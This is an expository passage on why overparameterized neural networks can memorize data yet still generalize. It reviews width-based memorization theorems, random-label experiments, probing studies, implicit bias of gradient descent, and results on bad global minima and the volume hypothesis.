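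The proof is similar to the interleaved-threshold construction. Nguyen and Hein first choose the lower layers so that different images produce different inputs to the wide layer. They then tie each wide-layer neuron's threshold to one training image and multiply the neuron's incoming weights by a number α. As α grows, the neuron's response to the images on one side of that image goes to zero, while its response to that image stays at a fixed nonzero value. The table of responses becomes triangular in the limit, so its rows are linearly independent once α is large enough. The proof uses a separate bias for every neuron, whereas convolutional layers usually have one bias per filter.

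The feature vectors form a matrix F with one row per image. If the rows are linearly independent, then for any list of targets y, the output weights λ = Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹y satisfy Fλ = y. It follows that a convolutional network with one output can fit any targets if its last hidden layer is the wide one (Corollary 3.6). According to the paper, a convolutional network with one hidden layer of N neurons needs only slightly more than 2N weights for this, while a fully connected one needs (d + 2)N. For MNIST, the totals are about 120,000 and 47 million.

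By Theorem 3.5, almost every setting of the weights gives independent features, so choosing the lower layers at random works with probability one. The theorem requires an analytic activation function, one that equals its Taylor series near every point, such as the sigmoid or softplus. The features are dependent only where certain determinants are all zero, and Theorem 3.4 gives a setting of the weights where at least one of them isn't. Because the activation is analytic, that determinant is an analytic function of the weights, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume.

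Nguyen and Hein leave open whether the theorem extends to ReLU, which is not analytic. It cannot extend in exactly this form. If the first layer's biases are negative enough, all of that layer's neurons output zero on every training image, and the weight settings for which this happens fill a region with positive volume. A result for ReLU would have to allow some failures or require more neurons.

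*The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) had earlier proved a similar result for fully connected networks with analytic activation functions. A layer of N − 1 neurons is enough in that case, because the next layer's bias acts as an extra neuron that always outputs 1. Nguyen and Hein also note that the result fails if the activation function is linear. The features of 60,000 MNIST images would then span at most 785 dimensions, one for each pixel and one for the bias, no matter how many neurons the layer had.

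### Why there are infinitely many global minima

In Theorem 4.5 of the convolutional paper, Nguyen and Hein proved that infinitely many weight settings have a squared loss of exactly zero under certain conditions. The network must have no pooling layers, which summarize each patch by its largest value. After the wide layer, the next layer must be fully connected, the layers must not widen again on the way to the output, and the activation functions must be smooth and either always rising or always falling.

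The simplest case is a network whose last hidden layer is the wide one. If its features are independent at some setting of the lower layers, solving for the output weights gives one perfect fit. The features stay independent when the lower layers change slightly, because a nonzero determinant stays nonzero under small enough changes. Solving for the output weights again then gives a second perfect fit with different lower layers. Moving the thresholds from 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 to 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6 was an example. Every small enough change to the lower layers gives another perfect fit, so there is a continuum of them.

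Extra width allows more perfect fits even when the lower layers stay fixed. A layer of 67,600 neurons has 7,600 more than the 60,000 needed to fit the MNIST training images, so the solutions of Fλ = y form a 7,600-dimensional space for each output. Any two of these solutions agree on all the training images but generally differ on a new image, unless its feature vector is a weighted sum of the training ones.

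When the wide layer comes earlier, the proof instead uses a next layer that produces exactly the same output for all the training images of a class. The remaining layers then have to handle only ten distinct points, one per digit. This construction works for any assignment of images to classes, including a random one, so the pattern in the training images alone doesn't show that the network has learned ten concepts or found anything the images of a class have in common.

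The theorem also limits where training can stop. A critical point is a weight setting at which the gradient of the loss is zero, so gradient descent makes no further progress. If the wide layer is the last hidden one, the gradient for the output weights is Fᵀ(Fλ − y), which is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by the network's error on that image. When the feature vectors are independent, this sum is zero only if every error is zero, so the fit at such a critical point is perfect. Nguyen and Hein extend the argument to networks with several layers above the wide one by requiring those layers' weight matrices to have full rank, meaning that the matrices lose no more dimensions than their shapes require.

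With analytic activations, the weight settings that violate these rank conditions have no volume. They could still matter, because the perfect fits also have no volume in weight space, and a bad critical point could in principle be among the exceptions. Nguyen and Hein argue that this is unlikely but do not prove it. The 2017 paper's guarantees have similar exceptions, and it also assumed that some weight setting attains the minimum loss. The later paper proves that one does by constructing a setting with zero loss.

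### How the condition compares with real networks

Nguyen and Hein tested the independence result on MNIST after adding the noise. They trained networks with sigmoid activations and the squared loss for 2,000 passes through the data, and varied the number of filters in the first layer from 10 to 100. The theorem requires 60,000 neurons, which the first layer reaches at 89 filters.

| Filters | Neurons in first layer | Rank of the features | Training errors | Test errors |
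|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,760 | 6,760 | 8 | 151 |
| 20 | 13,520 | 13,520 | 1 | 132 |
| 30 | 20,280 | 20,280 | 0 | 174 |
| 60 | 40,560 | 40,560 | 0 | 141 |
| 89 | 60,164 | 60,000 | 0 | 117 |
| 100 | 67,600 | 60,000 | 0 | 139 |

The rank is the number of independent directions among the feature vectors. In every network it was as high as the width allowed, and it reached 60,000 at 89 filters, as the theorem predicts. But the training errors had already disappeared at 30 filters, about a third of the width the theorem requires, so the width condition is sufficient but was far from necessary in this experiment. Less width can be enough because correct classification only requires the correct class to score above the others, rather than outputs that match exact values, and because the later layers also help to separate the classes. A perfect fit did not reliably improve prediction, since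 the network with 30 filters made more test errors than the one with 10.

The feature vectors at 89 filters were also only barely independent. The smallest singular value of F, which measures how close they are to being dependent, was about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the least favourable targets would need output weights about 50 million times as large as the targets. Such a solution exists mathematically, but ordinary training would be unlikely to find it.

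Nguyen and Hein also compared the widest layers of well-known image classifiers with the roughly 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. VGG, with at least 3 million neurons in its first layer, met the condition, as did Inception V3 and V4, with at least 1.3 million each. SqueezeNet narrowly missed it at about 1.18 million, and ENet, GoogLeNet, ResNet and Xception had between 700,000 and 1 million. The condition is harder to meet when practitioners train on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, as they often do, because this greatly enlarges the training set, as Zhang and colleagues note.

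A network can meet the width condition and still not be covered by all of the theorems. VGG's wide layer is its first, while Corollary 3.6 requires the last hidden layer to be wide. Theorem 4.5 requires the layer right after the wide one to be fully connected, and whether a convolutional layer would also work is an open problem. The theorem also excludes ReLU and pooling, which VGG uses. The result that still applies to such a network is that its wide layer can produce independent features. The zero-loss results cover the squared loss and other losses that reach their minimum at an exact fit, but not cross-entropy, which has no exact minimum.

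### Fitting N examples with far fewer than N weights

A perfect fit can require far fewer than one neuron per example. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that about √N weights can be enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the labels come from a finite set and the inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. The network is only 12 neurons wide but has about √N layers.

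The network stores the data in the digits of its weights. Suppose the inputs, after projection onto a line, are near 12, 35 and 78, and their labels are 4, 0 and 7. Two long numbers, 123578 and 407, hold this block of data. Given an input near 35, the network strips digits off the first number two at a time and compares each pair with the input. The second pair matches, so it outputs the second digit of the other number, which is 0. The actual construction does this in binary. For N = 10,000 examples, it would use roughly 100 blocks of 100 examples each, which keeps both the number of blocks and the number of steps needed to read one to at most about √N.

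A person can describe each step of this network. It finds the block, reads an entry, compares it with the input, and outputs the label stored with that entry. But if an input falls inside a block and isn't close to any stored entry, the network outputs zero, which isn't a useful prediction. This example at least shows that readable structure doesn't imply good prediction.

A network with so few weights needs about √N binary digits per weight, and Vardi and colleagues proved that this precision is unavoidable. A network with W weights of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) settings, while N examples have 2^N possible labellings with two classes. To be able to fit every labelling, WB must be at least N. For the ten classes and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a network with 32-bit weights would need at least 5,191 of them by this count. That is far fewer than the million or more weights in networks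 that people train on these images, but at any fixed precision the minimum still grows almost in proportion to N.

The number of weights needed also depends on the assumptions about the data. Siegel's *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) showed that if the inputs can be exponentially close together, the number of weights must again grow in proportion to N. Some robustness can be achieved with fewer weights. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies networks that keep the right label throughout a ball around each training input. One of its constructions, which builds on that of Vardi and colleagues, still needs only about d + √N weights, up to logarithmic factors.

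*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows how width W can be traded for depth L. If the labels come from a finite set and the inputs aren't too close together, a network can fit any N examples once W²L² is on the order of N, and a much smaller W²L² isn't enough. A network has roughly W²L weights, so a deeper, narrower network can fit the same examples with fewer weights. Ignoring constants, a million examples would need about a million weights in a network 1,000 neurons wide and one layer deep, but only 10,000 in one 10 neurons wide and 100 layers deep.

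When the targets can be any real numbers, however, a network needs at least n weights to be able to fit every list of n targets, no matter how deep it is. Yang and Yang explain that the possible lists form an n-dimensional set, while the outputs of a network with P weights form a set with at most P dimensions. The construction of Zhang and colleagues is therefore within about a factor of two of the minimum number of weights when n is much larger than d.

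All of these theorems are about whether there are weights that fit the data perfectly, and in most of the constructions those weights are set by hand. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether SGD could find a perfect fit in a network with far fewer weights than training examples.

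## Networks trained on random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on randomly drawn labels to learn whether SGD finds weights that fit arbitrary labels. A picture of a frog, for example, might be labeled "truck". Each image kept the same label throughout training, so the network had a definite target to fit, but nothing in the image helped to predict that label. Researchers call a network that fits such labels a memorizing network.

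### Fitting labels that have no pattern

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a small version of Inception, a small version of AlexNet (an earlier convolutional network), and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons. The small Inception is the CIFAR-10 network with 1,649,402 weights discussed earlier. On ImageNet they used the full-size Inception V3. They compared six versions of the data:

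- **True labels.** The original dataset.
- **Partly corrupted labels.** With probability p, a randomly chosen class replaces an image's label.
- **Random labels.** Every label is random.
- **Shuffled pixels.** One random rearrangement of the pixels applies to every training and test image.
- **Random pixels.** Each image has its own random rearrangement.
- **Gaussian pixels.** Random noise with the same mean and variance as the real images replaces each image.

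Zhang and colleagues kept the training settings the same when they switched from true to random labels, including the schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of SGD's steps. The small Inception still fitted the training data perfectly. With random labels, its loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training time grew only by a small constant factor. Random and Gaussian pixels were easier to fit than real images with random labels. The researchers suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same class, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

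The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without explicit regularization (techniques added to prevent overfitting). All four networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
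| Three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks trained on random labels learned nothing that helped them classify new images, since guessing among ten classes would also be right 10 percent of the time. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy was 0.11 percent, compared with 59.80 percent after training on the true labels.

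Common regularizers did not reliably prevent memorization. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. With both, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18 percent of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels and weight decay, the small Inception and the fully connected networks still reached a perfect fit, but AlexNet's training failed to converge.

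The small Inception fitted the training set perfectly at every level of label corruption, but its test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as corruption increased. At intermediate levels it still did better than chance on new images, so it must have captured some of the remaining relationship between images and labels while also fitting the corrupted labels.

### Why capacity could not explain good prediction

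The puzzle of why large models predict well is older than these experiments. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces it to work by Breiman in 1995 and Bartlett in 1998, and notes that it applies to overparameterized models in general. One traditional answer was that a model predicts well if it comes from a class of functions too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures how limited a class is. For n inputs and functions h that output +1 or −1, it is

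R = E[ max over h of (1/n)·(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E denotes the average over these random signs. The signs act as random labels, and R measures how well the best function in the class can match them. A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, since it matches random signs half the time on average. If some function in the class matches every possible list of signs, all the products equal 1 and R is 1.

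Under a standard bound for two classes, test error exceeds training error by at most R plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The bound is useful when R is small. If R is 0.05, it limits the test error of a perfect fit to little more than 5 percent. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that R is close to 1 for the networks they tested, and the bound then allows a test error of 100 percent, which no classifier can exceed anyway.

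The formula for R also does not include the true labels, so R is the same whether the network trains on true or random labels. The small Inception's training and test accuracy differed by about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the images has to allow for the larger gap, so it cannot explain the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes and also does not depend on the labels.

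*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of the work, describes the experiment as a test for any proposed explanation of good prediction, since a measure that comes out the same for natural and randomized data cannot be a good one. It also notes extensive work on tighter bounds since the original paper, but says a full mathematical account remains challenging.

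### From random labels to bad fits of the true labels

The two small Inception networks with test accuracies of 85.75 and 9.78 percent were trained on different labels, the first on the true labels and the second on random ones. The second network gives the wrong class for about nine in ten of the training images, so it is not a perfect fit of the true labels. It shows that the architecture can memorize labels and that SGD can train it to do so, but it does not show that the true labels have a perfect fit that predicts poorly.

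A network that can fit any labels on 50,000 images can fit the correct labels on 40,000 of them and wrong labels on the other 10,000. It then fits the 40,000 perfectly and mislabels the rest, just as the hand-built network with 2n + d weights mislabelled every test image.

SGD can find such networks too. In the experiments with partly corrupted labels, each network that fitted the whole dataset also perfectly fitted the images whose labels were still correct. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment designed to produce such fits by training networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and a "confusion set" of other CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks generally reached zero errors on both sets. Varying the size of the confusion set produced networks that all fitted the same 10,000 images perfectly but differed in how well they predicted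 an independent test set. The thesis *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) presents the same networks as global minima that generalize poorly.

Because the extra images influenced training, these experiments don't show whether SGD can reach a bad fit when it trains only on correctly labelled images. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that it can, if it starts from unusual weights. These weights come from first training the network on the same images with random labels, so preparing them doesn't require the true labels. Training then continues with the true labels, and the network ends up fitting them perfectly but predicting badly on new images.

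The solution set for the true labels therefore contains both good and bad predictors. SGD usually reaches a good predictor from an ordinary random initialization, and something other than the quality of the fit must explain this.

### Simple patterns before noise

Networks can memorize random labels, but they seem to learn real data differently. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real and random data. They trained a fully connected network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random initializations. The network classified many real examples correctly in almost every run, and many others wrongly in almost every run. Random examples differed much less in difficulty. This suggests that some real examples are easy because they share simple patterns with others, which pure memorization could not use.

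They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels on 20 to 80 percent of the examples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and then fell as they fitted the rest. So the networks learned patterns that carried over to new images before they memorized the random labels.

To measure how complicated the learned function was, Arpit and colleagues counted the held-out images whose predicted class they could change with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. A high count means that the boundaries between classes run close to the data. The count was higher for networks trained on noise, and it rose sharply when training moved from learning the real patterns to fitting the random labels.

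They found that regularization, particularly dropout, could slow the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. They concluded that networks do not fit real data by brute-force memorization. Their evidence concerns which examples a network gets right and when, so it describes how the function changes during training. The patterns the networks learned first were simple by these measures, but the experiments do not show that a person could state them.

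### Twenty networks that memorized the same labels

Memorizing networks could still treat new inputs predictably. If twenty pupils memorized the temperature worksheet and used David's nearest-temperature rule, they would all give the same wrong answers. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) tested whether memorizing networks behave like this.

Twenty convolutional networks were trained on each of three versions of CIFAR-10: one with true labels, one with random labels, and one with images made of random pixels. Within each version, the networks had the same data and settings and differed only in their initialization. Each network had three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and was trained for at most 100 passes through the 50,000 images.

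A classifier's scores can be converted into a probability for each class. Attri and Guth measured disagreement between the M = 20 networks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M)·(H(p₁) + … + H(p_M))

where p₁ to p_M are the networks' probabilities for one image, p̄ is their average, and H is the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. If all 20 networks are certain that an image shows a frog, the average is certain too, and the divergence is zero. If each network is certain but two choose each of the ten classes, the average is spread evenly, and the divergence takes its maximum value, which Attri and Guth scaled to 10.

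Networks trained on true labels disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels disagreed for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they grew more confident and disagreed more, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The contrast between agreement on the training data and disagreement on new inputs was even sharper for networks trained on random pixels.

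These networks therefore fit the same data perfectly but compute different functions, and SGD found all of them without any special preparation. The result also rules out a lookup rule like David's if every network measures nearness the same way. A network could still look up the nearest training image using a measure that depends on its initialization.

Attri and Guth compared the networks' disagreement with the disagreement expected from 20 equally confident networks that each picked classes independently at random. The random-pixel networks disagreed almost this much. The random-label networks disagreed less, which suggests that natural images lead memorizing networks to share some tendencies, although Attri and Guth did not treat the comparison as a formal test.

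A second experiment measured how many times a network must be shown an example before it memorizes it. This number would stay the same as the dataset grew if the network stored each example separately, but would rise if the examples had to share limited space. Attri and Guth trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and counted the passes through the data, each of which shows every image once.

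The number of presentations fell as the dataset grew, even for random labels. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes needed to reach 95 percent training accuracy on n examples was close to

t(n) = a + b/n

with b between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three versions of the data. The value of a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. For random labels, this works out to about 59 presentations per example with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000.

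Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not memorize examples independently, since adding unrelated examples can speed up the learning of each one. They do not identify the cause. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, where a is a constant number per example and b is a fixed number of about 75,000. At their batch size of 108, b is equivalent to about 700 updates of the weights, whatever the labels. The fall in presentations per example could therefore come partly from an initial phase that every network goes through, since a larger dataset spreads the presentations in that phase over more examples.

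The effect also depended on the training settings. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, the effect persisted for random labels but disappeared for random pixels on larger datasets. Networks trained on 12,500 or more random-pixel images did not finish memorizing them within 100 passes. Attri and Guth ran each combination of settings only once, and some random-pixel runs were unstable, so they offer the formula as a summary of their measurements, not as a general law.

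Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend. In their fully connected networks with 4,096 hidden units per layer, the number of passes needed to fit the data rose with the size of the dataset, and rose most steeply when noise replaced the inputs. The two studies used different architectures and stopping points, so neither trend necessarily holds for neural networks in general. Under the fixed settings, Attri and Guth's networks also needed to be about 30 percent wider to memorize random labels each time the dataset doubled, and about 40 to 60 percent wider for random pixels.

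### What memorizing networks learn from the images

A network trained on randomly labelled images can still learn patterns in the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found such a pattern in the first layer's weights. The small image patches that a convolutional filter covers vary more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to brighten and darken together. The directions of greatest variation are the principal components of the patches. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs and random labels, the principal components of the first layer's weights align with those of the data.

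The proof uses symmetry. The initial weights have no preferred direction and the labels are unrelated to the inputs, so only the variation of the inputs can distinguish one direction from another. Any rotation that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged must therefore also leave the distribution of the trained weights unchanged, which implies the alignment. In experiments on real images, approximately the same alignment appeared with both random and true labels.

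This structure made later training faster. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 different images. In many settings, the pretrained network learned the new images' labels, true or random, faster than a network that started from scratch. The advantage remained after they scaled the weights back to their original size, so the change in weight size did not explain the advantage by itself.

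In a small convolutional network, Maennel and colleagues discarded the trained filters and drew new ones at random from a distribution with the same variances and correlations. This recovered almost all of the advantage, so the benefit came from the filters' overall statistics rather than from any particular filter. The alignment is hard to see in individual filters, so they pooled the filters of 70 networks to show it.

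In later layers, by contrast, many neurons stopped responding in some settings when the network switched to new images, which slowed its learning. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to specialization on the memorized examples. A memorizing network can thus contain a regularity that a person can state precisely, even though the network predicts new labels no better than chance. The regularity describes the images and carries no information about the random labels.

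### True classes inside networks that predict at chance

Memorizing networks can also separate the true classes internally. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) used data augmentation to train networks on altered versions of each image, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured ones, and gave all versions of an image the same random label. They then examined the networks with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activity as its input. For each test image, the probe found the 20 training images with the most similar activity and used their true classes to classify the test image.

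For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy was 76.2 percent after training on random labels with augmentation and 12.4 percent after the same training without augmentation. It was 40.6 percent before any training and 91.3 percent after training on true labels with augmentation. The network trained on random labels with augmentation still fitted all the random labels on the original images. Its earlier layers grouped images by true class and showed little trace of the random labels, while its last few layers fitted the random labels and no longer grouped images by true class.

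Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the number of altered images. A network has the capacity to memorize 50,000 images one by one, but not the far larger number that augmentation creates. It can fit them all by giving the versions of each image similar internal activity, then attaching one label to the group. This seems to require features that also give images of the same class similar activity.

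To test the explanation, the researchers gave every altered version of an image its own random label. The labels became harder to fit as the number of versions grew, until the network could no longer fit them within 5,000 passes. The researchers also measured how far apart the network placed two versions of the same image, relative to two different images. The ratio was 0.68 with augmentation and 0.99 without it.

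The network works in steps that a person can state. It recognizes an image despite the alterations, then recalls an arbitrary label. This internal mechanism is orderly, but the network cannot predict the classes of new images. Like the hand-built lookup network, it shows that structure can exist without good prediction, although this network was trained with SGD rather than built by hand.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, recovered images' true classes from the internal activity of networks that had memorized corrupted labels and were trained without data augmentation. For each class, their probe finds the main directions in which a layer's activity varies, then assigns a new image to the class whose directions best match the activity it produces. In one version, the probe used the same corrupted labels as the network. With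 80 percent of the MNIST labels randomized, a fully connected network classified about a third of the test images correctly, while the probe on its later layers classified more than 80 percent correctly.

The probe could do this because the labels still contained some information. A random label is correct one time in ten, so 28 percent of the labels were still correct, while each wrong class accounted for only about 8 percent. A method that summarizes many examples at once can detect this difference, even though a network that fits every label individually predicts poorly.

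When all the labels were random, Ketha and Ramaswamy built the probe with the true labels instead. The probe's test accuracy was 95 percent on MNIST and 69 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, although the networks themselves performed at chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the probe reached only 4 percent.

Part of this success does not come from training. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran the same probes on networks with random, untrained weights, and the probes also did well there. A random network can leave classes separable because they were already separable in the images. With true labels, the probe did better on the trained network than on the untrained one in at least one layer of every model they tested. With corrupted labels, this was not true of some models, including the MNIST network with 80 percent corruption, so the probe's success on that network is not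 evidence that training had organized the digits by class.

A probe also can't show whether the rest of the network uses the information it finds in a layer. The true classes were available inside these networks, but their outputs did not reflect those classes. To find out what a network depends on, researchers have to change part of it and see how its outputs change.

### Dependence on single neurons

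Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set the outputs of more and more neurons to zero and measured how quickly training accuracy fell. In convolutional networks, they switched off all the neurons of a filter together. They expected accuracy to fall faster in memorizing networks, because storing unrelated labels should use more of a network's capacity than storing a pattern, making the removal of a random neuron more likely to do damage.

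The results supported this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks trained on partly or wholly random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, although accuracy did not always fall faster when more of the labels were random. Adding random noise to all the neurons at once had a similar effect.

Morcos and colleagues then trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, varying the initialization, the order of the training examples and the learning rate. All 200 fitted the training set almost perfectly, but the five with the best predictions on new images withstood the loss of neurons better than the five with the worst. Networks that fit the same true labels almost perfectly can therefore differ in how their computation is distributed among neurons, and this difference is related to how well they predict. The experiment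 does not establish that robustness causes good prediction, since the learning rate could affect both.

A network can be robust to losing neurons without being easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues also measured each neuron's class selectivity, which is 1 if the neuron responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. A highly selective neuron is easy to describe, for instance as a "frog neuron". If networks that predict well relied on such neurons, removing them should hurt predictions more than removing other neurons.

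In the MNIST networks, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. Batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, made networks more robust to losing filters and made the filters less selective. So good prediction did not depend on the neurons that were easiest to label by class. Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for simpler features, such as edges or textures, so the important neurons could still have had roles a person could describe.

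## How training picks one solution among many

A model with two weights shows how a training method can favour one perfect fit over another.

### Gradient descent on one equation

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = ux₁ + vx₂ and a single training example, the input (2, 1) with target 5. The perfect fits are the pairs with 2u + v = 5, which form a line. The squared loss is (2u + v − 5)², and its gradient is

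2(2u + v − 5) · (2, 1)

The error 2u + v − 5 changes during training, but the gradient is always a multiple of the training input (2, 1), so gradient descent can move the weights only along that direction. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.05, the weights go to (1, 0.5) and then to (1.5, 0.75). The error halves at each step, and the weights approach (2, 1). At (0, 5), the error is already zero, so weights that start there never move. For the new input (1, −1), the solution (2, 1) predicts 1 and (0, 5) predicts −5.

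The point (2, 1) is the closest on the line to the origin. Its norm, or distance from zero, is about 2.24, while that of (0, 5) is 5. Training also picks the perfect fit closest to the origin in any other linear model that starts from zero. The gradient of the squared loss is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by twice the model's error on it. The weights w therefore remain in the span of the data, which is the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. SGD also keeps them in the span, because each batch contributes only its own inputs.

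Any other perfect fit can be written as w + z, where z contributes nothing to the output on any training input. That makes z perpendicular to every training input, and so to w, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖w + z‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖z‖²

So w is the least-norm solution. If training starts somewhere else, the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the data never changes, so training ends at the perfect fit nearest the start.

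The loss contains no term that rewards small weights, so the preference for them comes from the training method. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias. It doesn't always improve prediction. If the true rule were u = 0 and v = 5, the least-norm solution would predict the new input badly.

The bias also depends on how the model is written. Suppose we replace u with p² and v with q², which still allows every pair of non-negative weights. Gradient descent with very small steps from p = q = 0.01 then ends near u = 2.49 and v = 0.02, and the model predicts about 2.48 for the new input. Both p and q now grow in proportion to their own size, but p's relative growth rate is twice q's. As a result, p ends up contributing almost all of the model's output.

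### What carries over to deeper models

In classification, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights after every label is right. The boundary between the classes can still settle. Suppose a linear classifier has to give a negative score at −2 and a positive score at 1. Any boundary between the two points works. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues that training on linearly separable data converges to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one furthest from the nearest training points. Here it is at −0.5, halfway between them. The starting weights don't affect the final boundary, because they become negligible as the weights grow.

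Results for deeper models are less complete. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists findings that gradient descent favours small weights under the squared loss, large margins under the logistic loss and, in linear networks, low-rank matrices, which combine only a few independent patterns. But *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that most analyses cover one kind of network at a time, and that many theorems assume that training converges.

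A preference for low rank can also conflict with a preference for small norm. For example, a table might have two rows, (w, 1) and (1, 0), where the data fix every entry except w. The norm is smallest when w = 0. Both singular values are then 1, so the table contains two independent patterns of equal strength. When w = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so the table is nearly rank one. A method that favoured low rank would increase w without limit, and the norm with it. Peleg and Hein also cite a 2019 paper in which Arora and colleagues hypothesized that standard penalties, such as a norm, cannot fully express the implicit bias of gradient-based training.

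### A starting point that leads to a poor fit

The two-weight model stays at (0, 5) if it starts there. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas produced a similar effect in full-sized image classifiers by training them on random labels before the true ones. For the first stage, they blanked out some pixels in copies of the training images and gave each copy its own random label.

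The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 percent in every case. Momentum, one of the techniques tested, carries part of each step into the next.

| Training on the true labels | From a random start | After fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
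| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first row is direct evidence that the starting point can lead SGD to a perfect fit of correctly labelled data that still predicts poorly. In that case, plain SGD moved the weights a distance of only about 0.2 times their final norm, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD changing a bad model just enough to fit the labels.

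With all three techniques, the distance from the bad start to the final weights was 12.4 times the norm of the final weights. The starting weights must therefore have had a norm more than 11 times that of the final ones, which means much of the movement away from the bad start came from shrinking the weights.

Liu and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias towards simple models is too weak to overcome such a start, and that explicit regularization matters more than researchers had thought. Yet plain SGD reached 84.8 percent from a random start without regularization. Either SGD tends towards good fits from a random start, or good fits are so common that it would be likely to reach one anyway.

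### Whether random search would do as well

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that fits that predict well fill far more of weight space than fits that predict badly. If so, almost any method that finds a perfect fit should find one that predicts well. They tested this with Guess and Check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats until a network labels all the training images correctly.

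Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training sets had to be tiny because guessing weights is slow. A function that labelled images by coin flips would fit 32 of them about once in 4.3 billion tries. The network could label every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Yet among networks with similar loss, measured after scaling their weights to a standard size, the guessed ones predicted about as well as those trained with SGD. Without matching for loss, SGD did much better, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss.

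Other experiments gave similar results. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that one image network predicted far better than a linear model with each of 13 training methods, 11 of them gradient-based.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect good fits to fill a large volume. If a small network can explain the data, a large one can do the same job with a few of its neurons, which leaves many of its other weights almost free. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this idea into a proof for ReLU networks. They imagine drawing a network of width W and depth D uniformly at random from all those that fit n examples to within a small tolerance, with every weight inside a fixed range. Suppose that a smaller network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network misses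 by more than the tolerance is at most on the order of

wdWD / n

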